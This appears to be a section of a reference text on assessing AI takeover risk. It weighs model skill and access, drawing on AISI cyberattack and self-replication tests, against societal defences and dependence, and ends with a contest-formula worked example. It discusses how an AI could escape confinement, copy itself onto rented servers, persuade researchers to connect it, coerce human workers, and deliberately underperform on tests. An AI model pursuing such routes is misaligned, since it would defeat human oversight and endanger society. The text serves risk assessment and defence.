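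The absolute conception is a poor guide to systems that are close to human ability or superhuman in only a few fields. It is also a poor guide when progress is slow enough for defences to improve, or when several developers have AIs of similar strength whose faults are largely independent. In these cases, it can exaggerate the danger from a single powerful model and understate the danger from a group. For example, a developer might test five models separately and correctly conclude that none could take over alone, even though the five could do it together.

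## Assessing the AI's side: skill, access and resources

An AI starts a takeover attempt with some level of ability, c, and some resources and access, r. Most public evidence about both comes from tests that developers and government institutes run on new models. The results reflect c and r together, because a model can show only what it can do with the tools, time and openings that testers give it. Anyone applying a result outside the test first has to decide which AI the takeover claim is about, and then separate the effects of c and r.

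### One copy, all copies, or many systems

"The AI" can mean a single running copy of a model, all the copies of that model, or all the AI systems that might act together. Suppose a developer runs fifty thousand copies of one model. One answers a bank's customers, another writes software for a power company, and most of the rest do office work. Each copy can reach one workplace, but together they can reach thousands and use far more computing power. Including other companies' models widens access further and may add skills the first model lacks.

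Larger units can do more, but assessing them requires more assumptions about coordination, because copies of an AI don't automatically share a plan or even know about one another. A sensible unit to assess is the largest group that could realistically work together in the scenario the claim describes, and assessors should explain how its members would communicate.

AI agents may need to communicate less than human conspirators would. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model building on another's progress against a target, which saved time and money. In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reused accounts and files that another agent had left behind, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Tests that start every attempt afresh exclude this kind of help, so they can underestimate what a series of agents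 could achieve.

The boundary of a single AI is also unclear. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, assesses AI systems instead of models. A system includes the model together with the instructions and databases that developers attach to it. For example, adding the documentation for attack software to the instructions may give the system a skill at cyberattacks that the model lacked. Developers also use scaffolding, software that passes the output of one running copy of the model to another. In one arrangement, one copy proposes several next steps towards an answer and another evaluates them, so a product that looks like one agent may contain several copies.

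Sharkey and colleagues recommend tracking and securing every copy of a highly capable model. A developer can do this only while it keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) private. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026, which lets other people run it on their own machines. Nobody can say how many copies of such a model exist or what they can access, so r for "all copies" is largely a guess.

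### What a system can do now, and what it could come to do

Sharkey and colleagues define three kinds of capability in terms of affordances:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given some hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could obtain them.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from its present position.

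Take a model that knows how to rent a server and copy itself onto it. Its developer first stores it on a disk, then runs it on a sealed machine where it can only exchange text with researchers, and finally gives it internet access and a payment account for some routine job. The model is the same throughout, but its capability to copy itself out changes:

| Situation | Can it copy itself out now (contextual)? | Could it get into a position to do so (reachable)? | Could it with suitable access (absolute)? |
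| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On a disk, not running | No | No | Yes |
| On a sealed machine, with researchers it could persuade to connect it | No | Yes | Yes |
| On a sealed machine, with researchers who would never connect it | No | No, unless it finds another way out | Yes |
| Online, with a payment account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two sealed machines differ only in the researchers using them, whose behaviour is one of society's defences. A system's reachable capabilities therefore depend partly on s, so a tester can't determine them by studying the system alone.

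Sharkey and colleagues use a similar example, a dangerous system that can communicate only through a single terminal, to argue that a sufficiently skilled system may have large reachable capabilities even when its contextual capabilities are small. They also note that highly capable systems are likely targets for thieves and are more likely to be able to escape on their own, so skill and access may rise together. This supports the absolute conception, but the terminal example is hypothetical. It illustrates how skill could lead to access but provides no evidence of how often this would happen.

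Sharkey and colleagues use "absolute" in a different sense from "the absolute conception". They call a system absolutely capable of takeover if it would succeed with at least one set of affordances. This is a far weaker condition than the absolute conception requires, since even a modest system might succeed with extreme enough access.

To estimate r, an assessor can begin with the factors that Sharkey and colleagues say determine a system's affordances: how widely people use the system and connect it to other systems, what tools and interfaces it has, whether it interacts with the world during training, and what guardrails restrict it. A guardrail might require human permission before the system goes online, spends money, starts new copies or runs code. A system that can't do these things now might do them later, so the assessor should ask who grants each permission and how the system could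 persuade or bypass that person.

Permissions also differ from some resources in that they are easier to take away. An operator can withdraw internet access from a machine it controls, but it can't so easily recover money the system has sent to an outside account or delete a copy running on somebody else's server. A system with few permissions today may still hold resources it acquired when it had more permissions.

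### Raw capability potential

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, also try to isolate the AI's own contribution, which they call raw capability potential. This is a system's inherent abilities, whether useful for attack or defence, independent of any external safeguards. They treat the rules on who may use the system, how easily it can be modified, how it spreads, its safeguards and the surrounding society as separate elements.

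They divide raw capability potential into breadth, the range of tasks and fields a system can handle, and depth, how good it is within a field. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has great depth and little breadth. The distinction helps address a problem with c, which represents ability as a single number. A broader system could attempt more ways of taking control, but its depth affects whether it could complete any of them.

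In discussing access, Corsi and colleagues are mainly concerned with who can reach the AI, while the affordances framework covers what the AI can reach. A secret military system might control a great deal of equipment despite having very few users. A free chatbot without tools might have millions of users but be able to act only through them. The AI's own access matters more directly for takeover, although users who follow its advice can extend that access.

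Raw capability potential is also an imperfect measure of danger, because the harm a skill can do depends on its target. Corsi and colleagues describe it as a system's power to harm or protect, based only on its technical capacities and without regard to protective measures. Estimating it therefore means, in effect, estimating what the system could do to an undefended society, and the best-known cyberattack tests measure something close to that.

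### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether AI agents can carry out a long cyberattack by themselves. The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent has to explore the network, exploit weak points, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones. The agent starts with network access and standard security-testing tools. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

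Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

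These rates are rough because they come from only ten attempts each. Three successes in 10 are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in 10 with a rate of about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the scores on this network alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. The case for the newer checkpoint is stronger because it was the first model to finish AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

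The practical meaning of a 30% success rate depends on what counts as one trial and how defenders respond to failures. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts on the same network and nobody notices the failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If the defenders notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%.

But AISI says that its network lacks the active defenders and defensive tools that real networks often have, and that the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. It concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had network access, but it can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. RAND also argues that tests of this kind should include active defenders.

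AISI said in April and May that it planned to add defences. But when it compared open-weight models with the leading closed models in July 2026, its simulated networks still had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for triggering alerts. Kimi K3's result from that month has the same limitation. The model finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

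Also in July, AISI's engineers ran a case study on their own research platform that came closer to a test against defences. They had AI agents search for security faults in a staging environment, a test copy of the platform with exactly the same detection systems and defences as the live one. One basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event, which suggests that some ordinary defences may not detect AI agents. It doesn't show that the agents could have defeated the platform's defences as a whole, because AISI was also running more advanced monitoring and the exercise was a search for faults to repair, with no defenders trying to expel the agents.

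Some of the skills the simulated attack measures would probably carry over to a defended network. A model that has finished it can keep a plan going over dozens of steps, find weaknesses it wasn't told about, and use what it learns on one machine to enter the next. Those skills belong mainly to c. The success rate is much less likely to carry over, since it also reflects the initial access, the deliberate weak points and the absence of defenders. Even the ranking of models might change, because a model that does well in the simulation by trying everything at once may do badly against a security team that responds to alerts.

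The computing budget is another part of r. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects it would improve further with a larger budget. A system with more computing power than the testers allowed might do better than it did in the tests, at least against a similar target.

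### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication tests come closer to measuring whether a system can turn a little access into more. AISI uses a set of tasks called RepliBench, which covers obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and keeping it running there. For example, a model may have to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

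AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and in a real attempt a system would have to complete several of them in sequence without being detected.

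A model's average success rate across separate tasks can be much higher than its chance of completing the whole sequence. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at the first of four stages, 80% at the second, 30% at the third and 20% at the fourth. Its average success rate is 55%. If the stages are independent and it gets one try at each, its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 4%. The best models in AISI's tests showed a similar pattern, doing well at simplified versions of getting money and computing power but struggling to copy themselves onto the new machines and stay there.

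If this pattern also holds outside the tests, an AI system might increase its resources well before it could survive without its developer. Anyone assessing takeover risk would then have reason to monitor its accounts and spending even when it can't yet copy itself.

A model that knows how to open an account or set up a server would still know how in a different environment. It might pass fewer identity checks there, because a bank can make its checks stricter, and how long a copy stayed on a rented server would depend on how closely the provider watched for it. A model that can replicate itself is harder to switch off and may gain more computing power, but it would still have to overcome opposition in order to take over.

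AISI's judgement about real conditions also covers only models released up to October 2025, so it is weak evidence about the stronger models of 2026. The later cyberattack results show improvement in related skills, but they don't test the whole sequence of self-replication.

### Reading a test score as power in the world

A model's takeover of a simulated corporate network does not show that it could take over real ones, or that it is close to taking over society, because the test leaves out most of what would determine either outcome. The network was small, vulnerable and undefended, and the attacker began inside it. Hacking is also only one of Bostrom's six superpowers, and the test gives little information about the others.

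Test scores can also understate a model's skill. In its shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Once AISI removed the limit, it always solved the sixth too. Better scaffolding can also raise scores. For one model, AISI found that its best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

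A single test score may overstate a system's power, because nobody resisted it, and understate its skill, because the testers limited its resources. These errors don't cancel out predictably, so an assessor has to ask separately how the system would do with more resources and how it would do against opponents.

### Reading a lack of access as a lack of ability

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system lacks an ability because it has had no chance to use it. During ordinary training on a fixed set of data, a model's outputs affect almost nothing in the world, so its contextual capabilities stay very limited while its absolute capabilities may grow greatly. A developer could therefore have a dangerous model before releasing it to anyone. Filters on public versions can mislead people in the same way, since a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to.

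A model may also fail a test without getting a chance to use the skill in question. The "Cooling Tower" network includes operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office computing sections. The newer checkpoint succeeded in May, which doesn't prove that the earlier version had the skill but does show how soon a conclusion based on its failure could have become misleading.

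Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. A model might also hide its ability. AISI found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to, though it had not caught any doing so unprompted by the time of its 2025 report. A negative result is more convincing if testers used large budgets and good tools and tried training the model further on the task. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that such training can give an approximate upper limit on what users could get from the model by prompting alone.

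Access can change much faster than skill. Researchers can connect an isolated model to the internet in minutes, and a thief who copies its weights can run it without any of the developer's restrictions. If a developer says its model can't take over because it is confined, the assessor needs to know who could end the confinement, deliberately or by mistake, and what the model could do afterwards.

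## Assessing society's side: defences and dependence on AI

An AI's confinement can end because someone decides to connect it, fails to guard it, or relies on it too much to keep it confined. Each of these depends on the society around the AI, which the notation used here calls s. Three features of that society matter most, and they pull in different directions on c*, the ability an AI would need for takeover:

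- Defences raise c*, because the AI has to overcome them.
- Dependence on AI lowers c*, because people have already given AI systems access and would suffer if they switched them off.
- The AI's own need of people limits what a successful attempt could keep. An AI that can't run power stations, make chips or repair machines without human workers might win a conflict and then break down.

A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might have excellent cybersecurity but let AI run its electricity grid with no staff able to take over.

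### Three points at which a society can stop harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to classify defences. It defines adaptation as changes to society that reduce the harm expected from AI, holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. In the notation used here, adaptation changes s while c stays the same. The paper compares adaptation to preparing for a warmer climate, as opposed to cutting emissions.

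They argue for adaptation partly because controlling the AI systems themselves gets harder as costs fall. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to build a system of a given ability, governments find it harder to supervise them all.

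Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. Adaptation can prevent any of the last three steps. In their main example, a criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. The initial harm occurs if the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's computers. The wider impact occurs if a foreign state buys the stolen designs and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

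- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and governments can threaten punishment.
- Defence reduces the chance that the emails work. The manufacturer can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
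- Remedy limits the damage after a theft. The manufacturer can keep false documents among the real ones. Governments can reduce the incentive for experienced engineers to work for the buyer, which often needs their know-how as well as the documents.

Together, several mediocre measures can give good protection. Suppose avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defence stops four-fifths of the rest, and remedy prevents serious consequences in half of the thefts that still occur. Then only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, of the original attempts do serious damage. But this calculation assumes that each measure works as well against attackers who got past the previous one as it does against attackers in general. Those who got past are probably more skilled than average, so the true figure would be higher.

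If the AI agent in this example were acting on its own instead of helping a criminal, hiding contact details would still slow it down. The threat of prison would not deter the AI, although it might make its developer more careful. Remedy would also be more limited. A takeover is by definition irreversible, so remedy has to work while people can still reverse the AI's gains, for instance by shutting down the machines it has copied itself to.

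Some remedies would help against any attacker. Bernardi and colleagues suggest preparing for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. These measures would make it harder to coerce a city by threatening its power supply, even if the attacker could outthink the city's security staff.

### How quickly defences improve, and whether they work

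An AI attempting a takeover has to overcome the defences in place at the time, so how quickly a society improves its defences matters as well as how strong they are now. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to repeat a three-step cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, and then carrying them out and measuring the results. The last step can be very slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

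AI itself could speed up the patching cycle, as Google DeepMind's proposal for patching infrastructure quickly assumes. Widely available systems may lag behind the most capable ones, so defenders who had the best systems first would have an advantage over a criminal using an older model. That advantage would be smaller against the most capable model itself, which might be the system making the repairs.

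Defenders can also use one generation of AI to prepare for the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model as crucial preparation for later generations. It acknowledges that preparing for unknown future incidents is difficult.

There is little evidence about how well most of these measures work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested. An assessor should therefore give a written plan much less weight than a successful exercise. A city with a plan for restarting its grid has thought about the problem, but a drill would show whether the staff can carry it out.

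An assessor also cannot assume that defences will improve by themselves as the danger grows. According to the same report, each organisation tends to invest too little in resilience because the benefits are spread so widely. A power company that prevents a regional blackout, for example, pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit.

### Measuring defences

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. They first define three abstract qualities and then choose measurable indicators to stand in for them:

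- Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society easier to harm. For a biological attack, one indicator is the number of hospital beds per person.
- Coping capacity covers what a society can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency plans and stockpiles of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the longer term, such as requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

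An assessor can fill in the indicators with statistics, expert judgements or questionnaires for officials. Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, using public data about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological attacks.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) extends the method to companies that deploy AI agents, to assess how one company's decisions change the resilience of the society around it. Several of its 16 indicators are closer to what a takeover assessment needs than the country-level ones. They include how widely a company has deployed its agents, what the agents may do without human approval, and whether anyone can halt them.

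Simons and colleagues tested their indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched the documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Together, the two trials give an idea of which information is available:

| Subject | Information found | Information missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia: chemical and biological attacks | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; scores for disease surveillance and medical supply chains | Number of specialists in chemical and biological response; availability of weapons materials |
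| Australia: cyberattacks | Attacks on 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees, against an OECD average of 19.5%; 15% of government bodies meeting required security practices in 2024 | How quickly organisations install security updates; how well the public understands AI; the long-term supply of security staff |
| Microsoft: AI agents | Descriptions of activity logs, agent identities and tests before release | Commitments to emergency shutdown; compensation for people harmed by agents; rewards for outsiders who find faults in agents |

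Even where data exist, they can be hard to interpret. Australia is in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, but only 15% of its government bodies met the required practices. Gandhi and colleagues used the country's 1.8 million software developers on the website GitHub as a stand-in for its cybersecurity professionals, though many developers don't work in security. They did not calculate an overall score, and they had no baseline for judging whether Australia's results were good enough.

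The Microsoft results have a different weakness, because they measure what the company discloses. Its documents describe checks that can stop an agent's risky actions, but they contain no commitment to an emergency shutdown. Microsoft may have unpublished shutdown procedures, and it may not carry out everything it describes. Nobody has yet tested whether companies that do well on these indicators have fewer or milder incidents.

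Neither framework directly measures resistance to takeover. Gandhi and colleagues considered a category for loss of control but left it out because the definitions needed to assess it were underdeveloped. Their indicators cover two important kinds of attack, and some indicators, such as the presence of terrorist groups, assume human attackers. A country with good results would have blocked some of the ways an AI could take control, but might still be vulnerable to manipulation or to AI systems it had put in charge.

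### Adoption and dependence

Dependence is the degree to which a society's essential functions rely on AI systems it can't readily replace or switch off. It helps a takeover attempt because AI systems that do essential work already have access they would otherwise have to gain, which raises r, and because people hesitate to switch them off.

Dependence on even ordinary software can be costly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications. Gandhi and colleagues put the losses at more than A$1 billion. The update caused this damage without hostile intent or intelligence, because so many organisations relied on the same product.

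Statistics on AI use are easier to find than statistics on dependence:

- Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.
- Microsoft said in March 2026 that 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, were already using AI agents, according to Simons and colleagues.
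- Microsoft also reported in 2026 that 16% of AI users were redesigning their work around agents that act autonomously.
- In Microsoft's own security operations, AI agents investigate 75% of incoming incidents without human help.

The first three figures are weak evidence of what would stop working without AI. A company counts as using agents whether it has one trial project or has handed over its whole accounts department. Microsoft sells agents, so it has an interest in making adoption look widespread.

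The last figure is more informative, because Microsoft develops AI as well as using it and because the figure gives the share of an important job that its agents do. But it still doesn't measure dependence, since it leaves out how difficult the incidents are and whether human staff could take over.

Suppose two power companies each let AI make 60% of the decisions about running their grids, and each would lose $10 million a day without the AI or people ready to replace it. The first company keeps trained operators who practise running the grid by hand and could take over in an hour, so switching off the AI would cost it about $400,000. The second has dismissed its operators and would need a year to replace them, so switching off the AI would cost it $3.65 billion. The companies would look identical in a survey of AI use, but the second would be far slower to act if it suspected its AI had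 gone wrong.

An assessor should therefore ask how long people would need to take over each essential function, and what would happen in the meantime. A different company's AI could shorten the wait, but only if it didn't share the fault that made people switch off the first one.

Some measures strengthen defences but also increase dependence on AI. Gandhi and colleagues count the use of AI security tools by governments and critical infrastructure as a strength, while Simons and colleagues count the wide deployment of agents as a source of vulnerability. Both can be right about the same product, because a system that catches attackers, like the AI security services in Drexler's prepared world, also has access it could exploit if it were misaligned.

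### Two routes to a state of vulnerability

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe how growing dependence could lead to a state of vulnerability, in which, as explained earlier, an AI has or could get everything it needs to cause a loss of control. They distinguish two routes:

- On the human-led route, people give the AI what it needs. They may misunderstand the system, accept the risk in return for its benefits, or feel forced to keep up with competitors.
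- On the AI-led route, the AI gets around its restrictions. For example, it might exploit a weakness in its software to reach resources that nobody meant it to have.

Assessing the AI-led route requires knowing how skilled the AI is and how secure its surroundings are, while assessing the human-led route requires looking at budgets, staffing and competition. A fairly unskilled system could reach a state of vulnerability by the human-led route, because people would take most of the steps needed to get there. Simons and colleagues report that Microsoft's plan for its customers describes such a progression, from AI assistants to teams of people and agents and then to highly autonomous "digital workers".

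The task an AI performs matters as well as the institution that uses it. Stix and colleagues contrast a military AI that transcribes archived documents with one that helps to select targets. A survey could correctly count both as military uses of AI, but only the second is directly involved in the use of force.

Stix and colleagues argue that a society in a state of vulnerability will probably suffer a loss of control eventually, because AI systems might be misaligned or malfunction. The strength of this argument depends on how long "eventually" is. A 0.1% chance each year comes to about 10% over a century, while a 10% chance each year comes to about 65% over ten years. They don't estimate the yearly chance, so their argument is better at explaining why the danger would persist than at showing how large it is.

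They also use "loss of control" more broadly than this reference uses "takeover". Their term includes disasters that people could contain at great cost. It also includes accidental malfunctions, such as an AI blacking out a continent without gaining control of anything.

### Why owners would let an AI go

The human-led route may seem to require unusual carelessness, but Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists several motives that could lead owners to release an AI deliberately:

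- They want the profits, or fear losing to competitors whose AIs act more freely.
- They think that confining the AI is morally wrong.
- They believe it is safe, either because it seems too weak to be dangerous or because they think they have aligned it with human values.
- They are desperate. Someone who is dying or losing a war might accept a small chance that the AI will save them.

Sotala later added criminal and terrorist motives. The variety of motives matters for assessment because different motives would apply to different people. Strict regulation might stop a large company from releasing an AI for profit but fail to stop a government on the verge of military defeat. The more groups have a sufficiently capable system, the more likely it is that at least one has a strong enough motive to release it.

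The risk of expensive mistakes should make owners more cautious, and Sotala accepts that it might hold back established companies. But he thinks it also lets new companies compete by giving their AIs more freedom than cautious rivals will. He points to automated share trading, which firms continued to use even though a software fault cost the trading company Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. That case shows that firms will risk their own money, but it is weaker evidence that governments would let them risk other people's safety.

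An owner can also lose control of an AI without releasing it. Sotala gives the example of an AI adviser that no employee dares to overrule. Staff may lack the time or skill to check its advice, and he notes that officials have a motive to follow it, because they can avoid blame for a bad outcome only if they did what the AI recommended. In his military example, the rules gave the operators of a missile-defence system the final decision, but they had only seconds to accept or reject the computer's plan, which may have been too little time for a meaningful choice.

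An assessor can look for this kind of dependence by asking how often people overrule the AI and whether they were right when they did. A very low rate could mean that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is really checking. Planting a few errors in the AI's recommendations would help distinguish the two.

### When control passes without an attack

If enough institutions hand over enough decisions to AI, people could lose control without any AI attempting a takeover or anyone intending harm. Bernardi and colleagues describe AI systems gradually replacing company directors, government policymakers and military commanders because they seem cheaper or better. The systems' work becomes harder to check, so people use other AIs to check it, which increases their dependence.

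Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop the most general version of this concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes can also reinforce one another, since those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence that no single AI had planned.

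This is the limiting case of dependence. Here, p is the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, so it has no clear meaning without an attempt. The useful question is whether people could still take back control of a particular function if they wanted to. Whether the outcome counts as a takeover depends partly on what "against its will" means, because people might freely choose each step but never accept the arrangement they led to.

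It also matters who ends up in control. AI has control in the relevant sense if AI systems make the important decisions and people can't change them. But if a few people direct those systems, most of humanity may have lost its influence to those people rather than to AI.

To prevent this, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could limit automated decisions in high-stakes work until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as they require trials for new medicines. Governments could also require human involvement in certain decisions and give agencies the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers. These measures would work best early on, while people still know how to do the work and the agencies don't rely on the AI they are supposed to remove.

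### What an AI would still need from people

An AI can also depend on society. It needs electricity and working computers, and at present people run the power stations, make the chips and replace broken parts. Sotala wrote in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI's need for people to produce better hardware would limit how fast it could build ever faster machines. But he added that manufacturers might already have automated much of this work by the time such an AI existed.

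The same need would limit what an AI could keep after a successful attempt. If a tenth of its working computers failed each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would still work after seven years. The AI wouldn't need a fully automated economy on the day it took control, but it would have to build one, or get people to maintain the computers, before too many failed.

An AI could get people's help by paying, deceiving or threatening them. An engineer at a power station may not know who ultimately benefits from the electricity, and wouldn't necessarily stop working if they found out. An AI that ruled through human workers would still have taken over if those workers couldn't remove it. Even workers who recognised what was happening would have to act together to stop it by withholding their work.

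When people and an AI depend on each other, an assessor can compare how long each could last without the other. Suppose a country could manage without its AI systems for a month, while the systems would stop within a day if engineers cut their power. The engineers would have a strong position. But the AI would have the advantage if it controlled the power stations and could run them for a year without staff, while the country's food deliveries would fail within a week of the AI stopping.

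Further automation could shift this balance quickly. A robot that can repair a data centre reduces the AI's need for people, and if the owner dismisses the human technicians, the owner also becomes more dependent on AI. The company and country frameworks described earlier have no indicator for this. Useful indicators would include the share of maintenance work in power stations, chip factories and data centres that machines can do without human help, and how long each facility could run without new parts from elsewhere.

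### The objection that society is too vague to measure

A sceptic might accept that society's defences and dependence on AI matter but object that nobody can measure them well enough for the results to be useful. The Australian trial supports this objection, because it produced dozens of facts but no overall score and no standard for judging them. Two assessors could choose different indicators, weight them differently, and reach opposite conclusions about the same country. A developer that wanted to release a model could also choose the indicators that made society look well defended.

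The usual reply is that any conclusion about whether a model can take over assumes a value for s, even if the assessment never mentions society. If a developer cites only its model's test results to claim that the model can't take over, it is assuming that society's defences are at least good enough to stop a model with those results. A critic who says that the same results prove the model dangerous is assuming weaker defences.

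The reply holds unless c* is nearly the same in every plausible society, as the absolute conception claims. In that case, leaving society out does no harm, but anyone who leaves it out for this reason has to argue for the claim first.

Measurements of the AI are also less precise than the objection suggests. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, at what level they become dangerous, or how to assess several of them in combination. Researchers even disagree about whether an AI would have to be able to copy itself. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on where people deploy an AI and what it can access, since organisations can examine and change both now. Going from a test score to a claim about takeover involves as much judgement as assessing society does.

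The objection is a good reason not to reduce a society to a single number. An assessor can instead apply the earlier test of changing the society, judging the AI against a well-prepared version and a badly prepared one that both fit the available evidence. If the conclusions differ, the assessor can look for the fact that makes the difference, such as whether a power company could run its grid without AI.

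## Comparing the two sides: a worked example

An assessor who has studied both the AI and the society around it still has to combine the findings. Economists have a formula for a similar problem, a contest in which two sides put in effort and one wins. The assessor can use it to see how skill, access and defence trade off against one another and which conclusions rest on guesses, but not to find the real chance of a takeover.

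### A formula for contests

A contest success function converts each side's effort into its chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known version to study rent-seeking, in which groups spend resources competing for a prize such as a government favour. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that battles, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits have the same structure. In Tullock's version, the ratio of the two sides' chances equals the ratio of their efforts raised to a power:

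p₁/p₂ = (C₁/C₂)^m

Here C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' efforts, and m determines how much an advantage in effort matters. Equal efforts always give even odds. A side with twice its opponent's effort wins 67% of the time if m is 1, 80% if m is 2, and 89% if m is 3. As m grows without limit, the chance that the side with more effort wins approaches 100%.

For a takeover attempt, let A be the strength of the attack and D the strength of the defence, and set m to 2:

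p = A²/(A² + D²), where A = skill × access

Skill corresponds to c in the earlier notation, access to r, and D to the defensive part of s. Hirshleifer notes that each side's resources could be weighted by their effectiveness, and multiplying access by skill roughly does this. Dependence on AI both raises access and lowers D. The calculation leaves out the AI's need for human workers, so p is the chance of winning control, not of keeping it.

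In a review of contest functions, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya found that four kinds of theoretical argument lead to the family that includes Tullock's formula. The formula therefore has good theoretical support, but these arguments don't provide any numbers for AI.

### Five cases

This example uses invented numbers to show how the comparison works. Nobody has measured skill, access and defence on a common scale, so the percentages are not estimates of real risk.

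| Case | Skill | Access | Defence | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Modest skill, little access | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 2. The same model with more access | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 3. The same model and access, stronger defences | 10 | 10 | 300 | 10% |
| 4. A more skilled model with little access | 100 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 5. A far more skilled model with little access | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 99% |
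| 5, with stronger defences | 1,000 | 1 | 300 | 92% |

The model with skill 10 goes from a 1% chance of takeover to a 50% chance when its owner gives it ten times as much access. A developer that tested only the model would find no change. Tripling society's defences then lowers the chance to 10%, again without changing the model.

A model with skill 100 and access 1 also has an even chance, so access can substitute for skill. In this example, connecting a modest model to ten times as many accounts and machines is as dangerous as training a model ten times as skilled.

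At skill 1,000, tripling the defences lowers the chance of success only from 99% to 92%. The absolute conception is now a fair approximation, because someone who knew the model's skill and nothing about society's defences could predict the result reasonably well. But the chance of failure still rises from 1% to 8%, which might matter to an AI deciding whether to try. If people could also cut the AI's access to 0.1, its chance of success against defences of 300 would fall to 10%.

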